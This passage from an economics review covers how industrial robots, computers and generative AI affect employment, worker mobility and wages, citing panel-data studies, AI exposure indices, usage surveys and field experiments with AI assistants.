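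Even the local comparison can mislead if one region's robots affect its neighbours. A car plant that automates may buy less from a supplier in the next zone, or its former workers may move there and compete for jobs. Either effect leaves the neighbour worse off, which makes the exposed zone's losses seem smaller. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how automation and AI affect regional labour markets, lists such spillovers among the limits of its estimates. It recommends combining regional data with records that follow individual workers. Company records are also useful, because French and Spanish companies that bought robots grew at the expense of competitors, which may be in other regions.

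These estimates of job losses all concern industrial robots, most of which were in factories. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) scores occupations across the economy by their exposure to robotics. The lowest-paid group of occupations scores 0.23 standard deviations above the average, and the highest-paid group scores 0.65 below it. The gap by education is wider. Jobs that require the least schooling score 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and those that require the most score 1.22 below it. If firms adopted robots in line with these scores, low-paid workers would face more displacement than middle-paid ones, and employment would shift towards better-paid jobs instead of polarising. But in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, low wages can keep people in simple jobs even when a machine could do the work.

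## Following individual workers and firms through automation

A count of clerks can show that an office has shrunk, but not whether more clerks left or fewer joined. An office with 100 clerks stays the same size if 12 leave and 12 join each year. If 16 leave and 12 join, it shrinks to 96, and some clerks have probably lost their jobs. If 12 leave and only 8 join, it also shrinks to 96, but the existing clerks don't have to lose anything, and the losses fall on people who would have become clerks.

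Panel data follow the same people from year to year, so researchers can use them to distinguish the two cases. Data from the United States, Switzerland and France suggest that routine work declined mainly because fewer people entered it. Some workers at firms that automated still lost income.

### Who leaves American routine jobs

In the task models, falling pay for routine work drives the weakest clerks into manual jobs and the strongest into abstract ones. Cortes (2016), in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, tested this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the American survey that Danieli later used. To rank workers by ability, he split each person's wage into parts:

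log w_it = θ_jt + γ_ij + controls + u_it

Here θ_jt is the premium that everyone in occupational group j receives in year t, and γ_ij stays constant for person i while they are in that group. A clerk who earns more than other clerks year after year has a high γ. The trend in θ comes only from people who stay in the same group, so it does not rise just because the worst-paid clerks leave.

An earlier version of the paper, *Where Have the Routine Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2012), covers 1976 to 2007. Before the 1990s, the most able fifth of routine workers were the most likely to move to another kind of work. After 1991, the least able fifth also moved more often than those in the middle. Workers at every level of ability were more likely to move up than down, but the least able were the most likely to move into manual jobs.

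| Destination | Chance of moving within two years, before → after 1991 | Pay growth over 2 years, relative to stayers | Pay growth over 10 years, relative to stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abstract work** | 10.4% → 13.4% | 6 to 12% higher | 14 to 16% higher |
| **Non-routine manual work** | 1.9% → 3.0% | about 14% lower | 5 to 12% higher |

The last figure is surprising because, a decade later, people who took a pay cut to leave routine work were ahead of those who stayed. Cortes classified them by the job they held after two years, so some will have moved on from cleaning or serving food during that decade. People who stopped working drop out of the comparison because they have no wage.

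Workers who stayed in routine jobs fell behind. By the mid-2000s the premium for routine work had fallen by 17 percent relative to manual work, while the premium for abstract work had risen by 25 percent. Cortes assumes that ability was worth the same in routine work throughout the period, which Danieli's results contradict, so the 17 percent is an average and the best-paid workers may have lost more.

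Surveys also misclassify jobs, which can make people appear to move when they have not. Cortes checked the years up to 1980, when the coding was more reliable, and again found the most able workers moving up and the least able moving down. Because the check stops at 1980, it doesn't show whether the increase in moves after 1991 is real.

### Fewer people start routine jobs

Cortes, Nir Jaimovich, Christopher Nekarda and Henry Siu measured how often Americans enter and leave routine work, using a government household survey that interviews the same people for several months. They report on VoxEU, a website where economists explain their research, that quits and dismissals account for very little of the decline in routine employment. Slightly more routine workers left the labour force, but the fall in entry into routine work mattered much more and was largest among people aged 16 to 34. An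 ageing population and rising college attendance do not explain this fall, because people of the same age and education also became less likely to enter routine work.

Switzerland looks similar. Gschwendt, in *Routine job dynamics in the Swiss labor market*, found that almost all of the decline in routine employment between 1992 and 2018 came from fewer people entering routine jobs, both from outside the labour force and from other kinds of work.

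Layoffs may still have been common. *Consequences of job loss for routine workers* (2022), a Swedish study, starts from the premise that the decline probably involved many of them. Firms can lay off many clerks every year without the total number of clerks falling, as long as other firms hire as many. If the layoff rate has not changed, it cannot explain why a stable workforce began to shrink, though each layoff may still harm the worker.

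### Four decades of French careers

The most detailed evidence comes from French payroll records. In *The Anatomy of Polarization*, Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026) followed about 1.9 million workers aged 25 to 64 between 1984 and 2021. They classified each person every year as doing manual, routine or abstract work, or as not employed. Routine work fell from 69 percent of jobs in 1984 to 53 percent in 2021, with nearly all of the decline after 1993.

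An occupation's share of employment can change because workers switch jobs or because people enter and leave employment. Entry raises the routine share only if routine jobs make up a larger share of entrants' jobs than of existing jobs. Suppose 600 of 1,000 workers have routine jobs and total employment then grows by 50. The routine share stays at 60 percent if routine jobs grow by 30, and falls by about 0.3 percentage points if they grow by 27. The table's entry and exit row measures this surplus or shortfall.

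| | Routine share, 1984–1993 | Routine share, 1994–2021 | Manual share, 1984–1993 | Manual share, 1994–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Net moves from manual jobs** | +0.20 | +0.08 | | |
| **Net moves from routine jobs** | | | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| **Net moves from abstract jobs** | −0.54 | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| **Entry and exit** | +0.25 | −0.09 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| **Total** | **−0.09** | **−0.52** | **−0.20** | **+0.12** |

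*Average change in percentage points a year. Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Routine jobs lost workers to abstract jobs at almost the same rate before and after 1994. Entry and exit together offset nearly half of this loss in the earlier period but none of it in the later one. This change accounts for about four-fifths of the faster decline in routine employment after 1994. Most of the rest came from a drop in the number of manual workers moving up into routine jobs.

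Falling entry therefore explains why the decline sped up, but not the whole decline. Because workers moved steadily into abstract work, routine jobs needed more new recruits to hold their share. Over the full 37 years, moves between jobs produced the entire fall in the routine share, while entry and exit had no net effect.

The change from +0.25 to −0.09 also depends on the financial crisis. The second figure is about zero if 2007 to 2009 are excluded. The surplus of new recruits clearly disappeared, but it is less certain that it became a shortfall.

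After 1994, routine workers' annual chance of leaving employment fell from 13.8 to 9.6 percent, in line with the fall in other occupations. The chance that someone without a job took a routine one also fell, from 22.5 to 16.4 percent, while the chance of taking a manual one rose. Cerina and colleagues calculate that the routine share would have fallen by 0.21 percentage points a year instead of 0.52 if routine jobs had kept attracting the same share of entrants relative to their size as before 1994.

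The break in 1994 came from white-collar routine jobs, which grew from 35 percent of employment in 1984 to 42 percent in 1994, then fell back to 35 percent by 2021. Factory and craft jobs shrank throughout, from 34 to 18 percent. The white-collar routine category is very broad and includes even primary school teachers, whose work nobody could program in 1994. But the changes in individual occupations fit the task view better than the category's label does. The annual chance that a person without a job became a company office clerk fell from 2.2 percent before 1994 to 1.3 percent in the 2010s, while the chance of becoming a primary school teacher hardly changed.

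### Whether French routine workers moved down

In Autor and Dorn's account, displaced routine workers without degrees move into low-paid services. Cerina and colleagues found no such net movement in France. People without a degree made three-quarters of the net moves from routine to abstract work, although graduates in routine jobs were three to four times as likely as similar non-graduates to make the move in a given year. Manual jobs grew because people who had not been employed took them.

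In a typical year after 1994, 2.7 percent of routine workers took manual jobs, and 8.9 percent of manual workers took routine ones. There were about three times as many routine workers as manual workers, so the net flow was small. Many people moved from clerical or factory work into manual jobs such as cleaning, but slightly more moved from manual to routine work.

Some workers might also move down after a spell without a job. Cerina and colleagues checked this by looking at people who returned to employment after one year away. Most returned to the same kind of work, while about 10 percent moved from routine to manual work and 11 percent from manual to routine. However, only 43 percent of gaps between jobs last a single year. The check leaves out longer gaps and everyone who never returned, who were probably hurt most by losing a job.

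The payroll records also leave out most self-employed people, including farmers, shopkeepers and doctors with their own practices, so a clerk who opens a shop counts as having left employment. In the original data, the entry and exit figure for routine jobs fell by 0.34 points. Cerina and colleagues used outside data to correct this estimate for the missing self-employed. The corrected fall was between 0.37 and 0.57 points, depending on their assumptions about who becomes self-employed. Even with the most unfavourable mix of occupations they tried, the figure fell by 0.17 points, so the missing self-employed are unlikely to account for the result.

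The French records are strong evidence about who stopped entering routine work, but only weak evidence that computers were the reason. French telephone and postal prices began to fall after 1994, and computer prices started to fall about twice as fast, which fits a break in office work. But in July 1993 the government had cut employers' payroll contributions for low-paid workers, which made manual workers cheaper to hire. *A Tale of Two Countries*, a study that fits an economic model to France and the United States, attributes American polarisation mainly to technology and French polarisation to changes in labour market institutions.

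### Recessions and routine jobs

Jaimovich and Siu found that almost all the fall in American routine employment since the 1980s happened during economic downturns. The jobs came back after earlier recessions, but not after those of 1991, 2001 and 2008. They argue that this explains the "jobless recoveries" of the period, in which output rebounded long before employment. In their account, technology gradually makes routine jobs obsolete, and firms wait until a recession to cut them.

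Large losses of middle-paid jobs in a recession are weak evidence of automation, because many of these jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in most downturns regardless of technology. It is stronger evidence if the jobs do not return. But Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries and found that, outside the United States, middle-skilled employment had not become slower to recover. Industries with more routine work or more robots did not recover more slowly either. If the same technology was available everywhere, it should not have caused jobless recoveries in only one country.

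French figures support either side, depending on whether routine work is measured as a share of all jobs or of everyone aged 25 to 64. The share of jobs declined steadily from 1994. The share of people slipped only from 46.6 percent in 1984 to 43.8 percent in 2008, then dropped to 39.6 percent by 2015 and did not recover. The share of jobs fell earlier because total employment was growing, mostly as more women took jobs, and most of the added jobs were not routine.

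### Workers at firms that automate

A national average can hide workers' losses at the small number of firms that automate in any year. James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge looked for these losses in the Netherlands, where official surveys record how much firms spend on automation services. They defined an automation event as a year in which this spending, as a share of a firm's costs, rose to at least three times its usual level. They compared the firm's established workers with similar workers at firms that automated several years later. Because both groups worked for firms that chose to automate, the comparison is less affected by other differences between firms that automate and firms that don't.

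After an automation event, workers became more likely to leave the firm and spent more days without work, but their daily pay hardly changed. Over five years they lost roughly a tenth of one year's earnings on average, and benefits replaced only part of this loss. Older workers and those with long service lost the most.

The losses were smaller and more gradual than those after a mass layoff. They are compatible with the French results, because a rise in departures at automating firms need not raise the national departure rate. But they show that falling entry does not account for all the effects of automation. In the French records, people with many years in an occupation were the least likely to leave it, and the Dutch results suggest that such workers have the most to lose when they do.

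Johannes Hirvonen, Aapo Stenhammar and Joonas Tuhkuri found more encouraging results in Finland, where they compared manufacturers that received a government subsidy for new technology with similar applicants that did not. The subsidised firms bought more advanced machinery and then employed more people, with little change in the mix of skills. They mostly used the machines to make new products rather than to make the old ones with fewer workers.

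The Dutch and Finnish results can both be true. A firm that loses five experienced workers and hires ten others has grown, even though the five may be worse off. The effect on jobs also depends on why a firm buys a machine. A manufacturer that wants to cut parts to a finer tolerance may gain new customers and need more staff to serve them, whereas a supermarket that installs self-service checkouts is trying to save on cashiers. Firms that apply for a subsidy to expand are more likely to resemble the manufacturer.

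### Why adopters grow while their competitors shrink

An industry can lose jobs even if every firm in it that automates hires more people. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people and make 100 chairs a day. Firm A buys robots and now needs only 80 workers to make 100 chairs a day, so it cuts its price. Its sales rise to 150 chairs a day, while Firm B's fall to 60. Firm A then employs 120 people and Firm B employs 60, which is 20 fewer in total than before.

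| | Chairs a day | Workers per chair | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A** | 100 → 150 | 1 → 0.8 | 100 → 120 |
| **Firm B** | 100 → 60 | 1 | 100 → 60 |
| **Industry** | 200 → 210 | | 200 → 180 |

Firm A has gained 20 workers, and a researcher who compared it with Firm B would conclude that robots create jobs. But the industry as a whole has lost 20 workers, because most of Firm A's extra chairs replaced ones that Firm B used to make with more labour per chair. If none of Firm A's new customers would otherwise have bought a chair, Firm B would have kept its 100 workers and the industry would have gained 20.

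French manufacturing followed the first pattern. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge identified 598 firms, out of about 55,000, that bought robots between 2010 and 2015. These firms were large and together employed about a fifth of all manufacturing workers. They became more productive and took on more staff, though the share of production workers in their workforce fell. Their competitors lost jobs, and the net effect on industry employment was negative. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, describe the wider research on robots in similar terms.

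Successful firms may be the ones that can afford robots, in which case some of their growth would have happened anyway. Comparing adopters with other firms would then overstate how much robots help the firms that adopt them, and could overstate how much they harm competitors.

### Robots and the chance of a better job

Automation can affect people who keep their jobs by removing the better job they expected to get next. Petrova and colleagues measured this with "career value", the lifetime earnings a worker can expect from a given occupation in a given place, with later earnings counting for less.

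In a simplified two-year example, a job that pays 30,000 a year, with an even chance of promotion to 50,000 in the second year, has expected earnings of 70,000 (30,000 + 40,000). A job that pays 33,000 a year with no chance of promotion brings in 66,000. If the chance of promotion in the first job falls to one in ten, its expected earnings fall to 62,000, although its starting wage has not changed.

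To estimate workers' actual chances of changing occupation, the researchers used more than 18 million American CVs posted on job boards between 2000 and 2017. Rising wages added about $16,100 to the average career value between 2000 and 2016, but worse prospects of moving to a better-paid occupation reduced it by $12,500. In 2004, for example, production workers often went on to jobs in management or engineering, but fewer did by 2016.

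Robots explain part of the decline. Using the same kind of regional comparison as the studies of robots and local jobs, Petrova and colleagues estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered local career values by about 1.5 percent, or $3,360. Two-thirds of this loss came from lower wages and a third from fewer moves into better-paid work. A degree gave little protection. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, probably because they had invested in skills for a particular career, whereas younger workers could still choose another.

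These results seem to conflict with the French ones, in which promotion from routine to abstract work continued at the same pace. Part of the difference may come from the measures. The French study counts moves between three broad groups, so it misses a machinist's lost chance of becoming a supervisor, since both jobs are in the routine group. The American study counts any move to a better-paid occupation, but its sample is people who post CVs online, and they may not be typical of factory workers. The effect on promotion may also differ between the two countries, but nobody has yet applied the same measure to both.

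## Measures of which jobs machine learning can do

Economists studying robots and cash machines had years of records from after the machines arrived. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code on request, spread widely only after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so economists have relied heavily on estimates of what it could do. Most of the recent estimates, which give each occupation an exposure score, place well-paid professional work near the top and manual trades near the bottom, but scores vary for clerical work, where earlier computers displaced many people.

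### How examples replace rules

Suppose an insurer wants software to pick out complaints from its customers' letters. With machine learning, engineers collect 100,000 letters that clerks have already sorted and have the software guess each letter's label. A training program then adjusts the software's internal numbers to bring its guesses closer to the clerks' decisions, so nobody has to write rules for identifying complaints.

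Whether machine learning can automate a task depends less on whether anyone can write the instructions than on whether engineers can get enough examples and tell good results from bad ones. Non-routine work in programming, law and analysis has become much easier to automate because people in those jobs have produced enormous amounts of digital text that models can learn from. Dressing frail patients is also non-routine, but it hasn't become much easier to automate because the people who do it have produced very little such text.

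Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had a language model score about 19,000 tasks on features such as the amount of training data and the need for tacit knowledge. He also scored how much people differ in ability, which is much less for crossing a cluttered room than for proving a theorem. Schaal takes small differences as a sign that evolution has had a long time to refine a skill, which makes it hard for engineers to match. Management and science were the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction the least.

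AI use also departs from the old boundary between routine and non-routine tasks. Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025), in *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, studied four million interactions with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and found the most use in creative, complex tasks with little routine. People may use AI less for routine tasks because ordinary software already does many of them, not because AI does them badly. The routine score also includes a rating of how easily a task can be automated, so using it to explain automation is partly circular.

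### What people use AI for at work

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. They took the ten most important tasks in each worker's occupation from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They asked each worker which of these tasks they did and which they used generative AI for.

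By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used AI in their jobs. Across the four survey rounds, 61 percent of people who read documents for technical information used AI for that task, as did 58 percent of those who analysed data for trends. Nobody reported using it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. Even in the tasks best suited to AI, no more than 70 percent of people used it.

Other surveys give lower figures. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) puts AI use at work at roughly 35 to 39 percent at the end of 2025. In September 2025, Pew Research Center found that 21 percent of workers said at least some of their work was done with AI. Adoption was rising, but the wording of the questions also affects the figures. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to check an email might say that they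 use AI for their job but not that some of their work is done with AI.

Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with Claude by what they produced. Documents and reports made up 20 percent of work conversations, explanations 9 percent and email drafts 7 percent. People increasingly hand over whole tasks. In the chat and Cowork versions of Claude, the median conversation that produces an article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which can work unattended for hours, the median session that produces a blog post has one human instruction.

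In July 2026, Epoch AI found that one in five American workers said AI now did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team had previously given to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common example, reported by 7.1 percent of workers.

### Scoring a secretary's job

The most influential scores come from a method that Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors introduced in 2023. They had GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, kept this test but updated the instructions for systems that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Each task goes into one of four classes:

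- **E0:** AI cannot halve the time, often because the task is physical or has to happen in person. The score is 0.
- **E1:** A general-purpose AI system can do it. The score is 1.
- **E2:** It would take additional software or access to the firm's internal data. The score is 0.5.
- **E3:** It depends on AI that can interpret images or video. The score is 0.5.

An occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by working time:

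exposure = Σ (task's share of working time × task's score)

The table applies the formula to a hypothetical secretary.

| Task | Share of time | Class | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafting letters and emails** | 35% | E1 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 |
| **Recording invoices in the firm's own accounts system** | 40% | E2 | 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| **Receiving visitors and sorting post** | 25% | E0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |
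| **Total** | 100% | | **0.55** |

The weight of 0.5 is a convention. It expresses how much a time saving should count today if it depends on software that may not exist yet, and no measurement can settle that. If the weight were 0, the secretary's exposure would be 0.35, and if it were 1, it would be 0.75. The choice has a very large effect on national totals. Mouchel and colleagues counted the Americans in occupations with exposure above 0.5:

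| Weight on E2 and E3 | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| **0.5** | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| **1** | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

The 2026 totals vary less because the newer ratings put far fewer tasks in E2 and E3. Those ratings come from seven fairly small AI models, which received recent news and research about each task, details of working conditions and instructions to break the task into steps. Without this information and these instructions, the same models' ratings put 69 million workers above the 0.5 threshold instead of 39 million. Small models may also underestimate what the most capable systems can do.

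### Patents, ratings and records of use

Michael Webb, whose work Schaal summarises, compared the wording of job tasks with the wording of patents. An occupation scores highly if inventors have patented many ways to do its tasks. He found that AI, unlike earlier automation, was aimed mainly at high-skilled work. Patents show what inventors are working on, and because they go back decades, the method also works for older technologies. But many patents never become products, and Webb's scores predate ChatGPT.

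Ratings can cover tasks that nobody uses AI for yet, but they depend on the rater's judgement. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index combines the views of workers and experts with predictions from an AI model, and ranks clerical occupations as the most exposed.

Usage records show what people do with AI, at least on one company's platform. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, but a conversation rarely reveals the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a contract may look like an editor. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations had been classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that employ 2.4 percent of workers. They compared their survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and no correlation between any two of the four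 sources was above 0.4.

Feasibility ratings and records of use are not fully independent. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure counts a task only if it was rated feasible in the 2023 ratings, so some agreement between the two is built in.

The survey offers a separate check on the older scores. A 2021 score by Edward Felten and two co-authors explains 53 percent of the variation in use between occupations. It links the abilities an occupation needs to what AI systems have demonstrated. Webb's patent score explains 23 percent of the variation, and a 2018 rating of tasks' suitability for machine learning explains less than 1 percent. Eloundou's ratings explain 5 percent if E2 tasks have no weight and 50 percent if they have full weight. One likely reason for the difference is that much of the extra software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists.

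### Which jobs are exposed

Exposure to AI rises with pay. In Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* (2023), the most exposed jobs paid an average of $33 an hour in 2022 and the least exposed paid $20. The newer ratings have the same slope:

| Average exposure | Lowest-paid fifth of workers | Highest-paid fifth |
|---|---|---|
| **2023 ratings** | 0.18 | 0.50 |
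| **2026 ratings** | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| **2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use** | 0.09 | 0.42 |

The slope is proportionally steepest in the last row, partly because Claude's users are concentrated in computing and other knowledge work. A low score for a warehouse job could mean that few warehouse workers use Claude.

Well-paid occupations are the most exposed to AI, while the lowest-paid are the most exposed to robots. Earlier software mainly replaced routine work in the middle of the pay scale. If firms automated strictly in line with AI exposure, demand would fall most for well-paid work, which would partly reverse the earlier shift away from middle-paid work.

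| Kind of work | Task ratings | Workers who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Professional** | High: market research analysts 0.89, paralegals 0.86 | Software developers 79%, personal financial advisers 80% |
| **Clerical** | High in 2023, lower in 2026 | Customer service representatives 30%, data entry keyers 27%, tellers 18%, receptionists 8% |
| **Manual** | Low | Janitors 14%, general maintenance workers 11%, painters 10% |
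| **Care and health** | Mostly low: general paediatricians 0.05 | Licensed practical nurses 10% |

*Ratings are the 2026 ones fitted to Claude use, unless stated otherwise. Usage figures pool four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026.*

The ratings of individual occupations can change drastically. Between 2023 and 2026, the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. Small samples also make some of the survey figures unreliable. Bick and colleagues found that 61 percent of construction equipment operators used generative AI, three times what the 2023 ratings would predict. However, they report occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and a sample that small has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

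The gap between predicted and actual AI use in clerical work is too consistent to be sampling error. Based on the 2023 ratings, 54 percent of receptionists and 61 percent of customer service representatives would be expected to use AI, but only 8 percent and 30 percent did. Bick and colleagues suggest that this is because these workers often follow fixed procedures, handle confidential data and have little incentive to experiment.

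Clerks could still lose their jobs to AI even though they use it little. An analyst uses AI by opening a chatbot, but a firm can install an automated telephone service without its receptionists using it at all. Surveys of workers are therefore better at measuring AI that helps people do their jobs than AI that replaces them. If the ratings of what AI can do are right, clerical work could keep declining even while professionals use AI most.

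### Automating and assisting uses

Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document". A conversation counts as augmentation if the user works through the task with Claude, checks their own work or learns something. According to the trade site PPC Land, augmentation made up 53 percent of conversations on Claude.ai in February 2026.

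Separating assisting uses of AI from automating ones changes the relationship with pay. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, combined Claude usage data published in early 2025 with American wages from 2024. The overall average wage was about $38 an hour. The ten occupations where assisting uses most exceeded automating ones paid an average of $55, while the ten where automating uses most exceeded assisting ones paid $33.

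They also controlled for workers' characteristics and the content of their jobs. Wages were 0.5 percent higher for each 1 percent increase in total exposure. When they separated the two kinds of use, wages were 2.5 percent higher for the same increase in exposure to assisting uses and 2.3 percent lower for automating ones.

The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Taken literally, the estimates imply that 10 percent more automating use goes with about a fifth less pay. Occupations with a lot of one kind of use also tend to have a lot of the other, so the two are hard to separate. The wage data predate the published usage data, so the results describe which jobs use AI in which way and cannot show that AI changed anyone's pay.

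Anthropic's newer data also suggest that people stay more involved in better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the lowest-paid third, and Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn.

But the labels describe a conversation, not what happens to the job. A translator who pastes in a document and corrects the result has automated a task but kept the job. Assistance can also harm some workers. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) used patents to separate labour-saving from labour-augmenting technology. The augmenting kind raised employment in the occupations it affected, but predicted lower earnings growth for older and highly paid workers already in them.

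### Why exposure does not predict job loss

The hypothetical secretary spends 35 percent of the week on tasks that would take half as long with AI and no additional software. That would save 17.5 percent of the week, so an office with six secretaries could manage with five. But an office with one secretary still needs somebody to receive visitors, so it would have to keep the secretary and might assign other work in the time saved. A job can therefore remain even when AI does some of its tasks well, because the same person also does the others.

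Employment also depends on demand. If cheaper correspondence led firms to want 21 percent more of everything the six secretaries do, they would keep all six. An exposure score does not measure how much demand from customers or managers would grow, which determined how many tellers banks employed after cash machines arrived.

Cost is also missing from the score. A firm may have to connect AI to its records, check the output and accept liability for errors. These costs may outweigh the savings, especially where the work is badly paid. Bick and colleagues express the decision as a simple condition, in which worker i uses AI for task t if

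g_t > μ_t + ξ_i + ε_it

Here g_t is the gain in productivity, μ_t is the cost of using AI for that task, ξ_i is the worker's difficulty in using it, and ε_it covers everything else. Exposure scores are meant to measure only g_t.

Whether somebody uses AI for a given task depends heavily on the worker. Differences between tasks explain 11 percent of the variation in use, and adding lasting differences between individuals raises this to 44 percent. Some people use AI for much of their work while others in the same occupation use it for none, perhaps because of their experience, their attitudes or their employer's rules.

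Even a perfect measure of use would not show how the value of a worker's skill changes. The lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) contrast ride-hailing with accounting. Navigation software made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, though the cars still needed drivers. Accounting software took over supporting tasks, but accountants' expertise remained in demand.

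## Experiments that give workers AI tools

An exposure score estimates where AI could save time, but not whether it would help weaker workers more than stronger ones. Economists test this by giving an AI tool to only some workers, or to some earlier than others. In most of these studies, the weaker workers improved more. This narrows the performance gap between people doing the same task, but the gap in their pay may not narrow.

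### The early results

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published the best-known early trial in 2023. They gave about 450 university-educated professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, and let a random half use ChatGPT for the second. Autor summarises the results in his lecture slides. With ChatGPT, the second task took 17 minutes instead of 27, and the average grade was 4.5 out of 7 instead of 3.8. People who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes.

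Most participants let ChatGPT do the writing. A third submitted its first draft unchanged, and on average ChatGPT users' grades were no higher than those given to its unedited output. Grades converged largely because participants were submitting work written by the same program. The tasks also suited ChatGPT because they required clear, generic prose and no knowledge of a particular customer.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents on the job. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies. Its developer had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and by around 30 percent among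 less skilled and less experienced agents. With the assistant, agents two months into the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly.

The firm randomised access to the assistant only in a pilot with about 50 workers. Otherwise it introduced the assistant in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, and managers chose who got it when. They seem to have favoured stronger agents, since those who got the assistant were already solving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who did not have the assistant at the time. They also repeated the analysis using the date when an agent's team first got access, which depends less on that agent's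 ability, and found a larger gain.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results from other occupations. In a trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, GPT-4 improved the work of the initially weaker half by about 43 percent and that of the stronger half by 17 percent. In three trials with 4,867 software developers, a coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26 percent, with larger gains for the less experienced.

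### A gap between education groups

People who share an employer and an occupation tend to have similar schooling, so these studies provide little evidence on the gap between graduates and everyone else. Cruces and colleagues ran a randomised trial outside firms to measure it. Between September and November 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course.

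Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. They had to work out the cause from a short report with a table and a chart, then reply with a solution. The session took about 20 minutes, and participants earned up to $18. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4.1.

| | Without AI | With AI |
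|---|---|---|
| **Less educated** | 0 | 1.24 |
| **More educated** | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| **Gap** | **0.55** | **0.14** |

*Average score in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set to 0.*

AI closed about three-quarters of the gap in scores between more and less educated people, and less educated people who had it easily outscored more educated people who did not. An AI model graded the answers and could have given higher grades to AI-written text. However, two economics students who marked a tenth of the answers largely agreed with its grades.

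Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among people who had just used the assistant, the more educated were ahead again, by 0.20 standard deviations. The gap was 0.30 among those who had never had it, but the difference between the two is within the margin of error. The assistant had equalised people's answers much more than their understanding. Some users did learn from it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the ones who also spent longer on the task did far better afterwards, though they may simply have been more diligent.

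In *No great equalizer*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023) had earlier tested a representative sample of British adults. Without AI, more educated people did no better on the tasks than less educated people, so AI had no education gap to close.

### Losses among the best workers

In January and February 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba ran a randomised trial with 5,940 support agents on its shopping platform Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. About half got an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that access cut the time agents took to identify a problem by 8 percent and slightly raised customers' ratings. It did not reduce the number of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, perhaps because the assistant gave agents no new power to grant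 refunds or exchanges.

The averages conceal large differences between agents.

| Agents by earlier customer rating | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Lowest fifth** | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| **Second fifth** | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| **Middle fifth** | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| **Fourth fifth** | −7.1% | no clear change |
| **Highest fifth** | −3.9% | −0.28 |

*Effect of access to the assistant.*

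When the best agents used the assistant, their replies took about 9 percent longer. Ni and colleagues suggest that these agents used the time they saved to handle more chats at once, which left customers waiting. The best agents' customers were also slightly more likely to come back with the same problem.

The rating effects may be exaggerated. Agents' unusually low or high ratings in one month tend to move back toward the average in the next, even without any help. Among agents in the lowest fifth who had the assistant, ratings rose by 0.80 points from one month to the next. The estimated effect is almost exactly the same size, so it makes no allowance for natural recovery.

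Experienced software developers also did worse with AI in a trial by the research group METR, cited in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026). They were working on code they knew well, and the AI tools slowed them down. Coding tools have improved greatly since the trial.

### When skilled workers gain more

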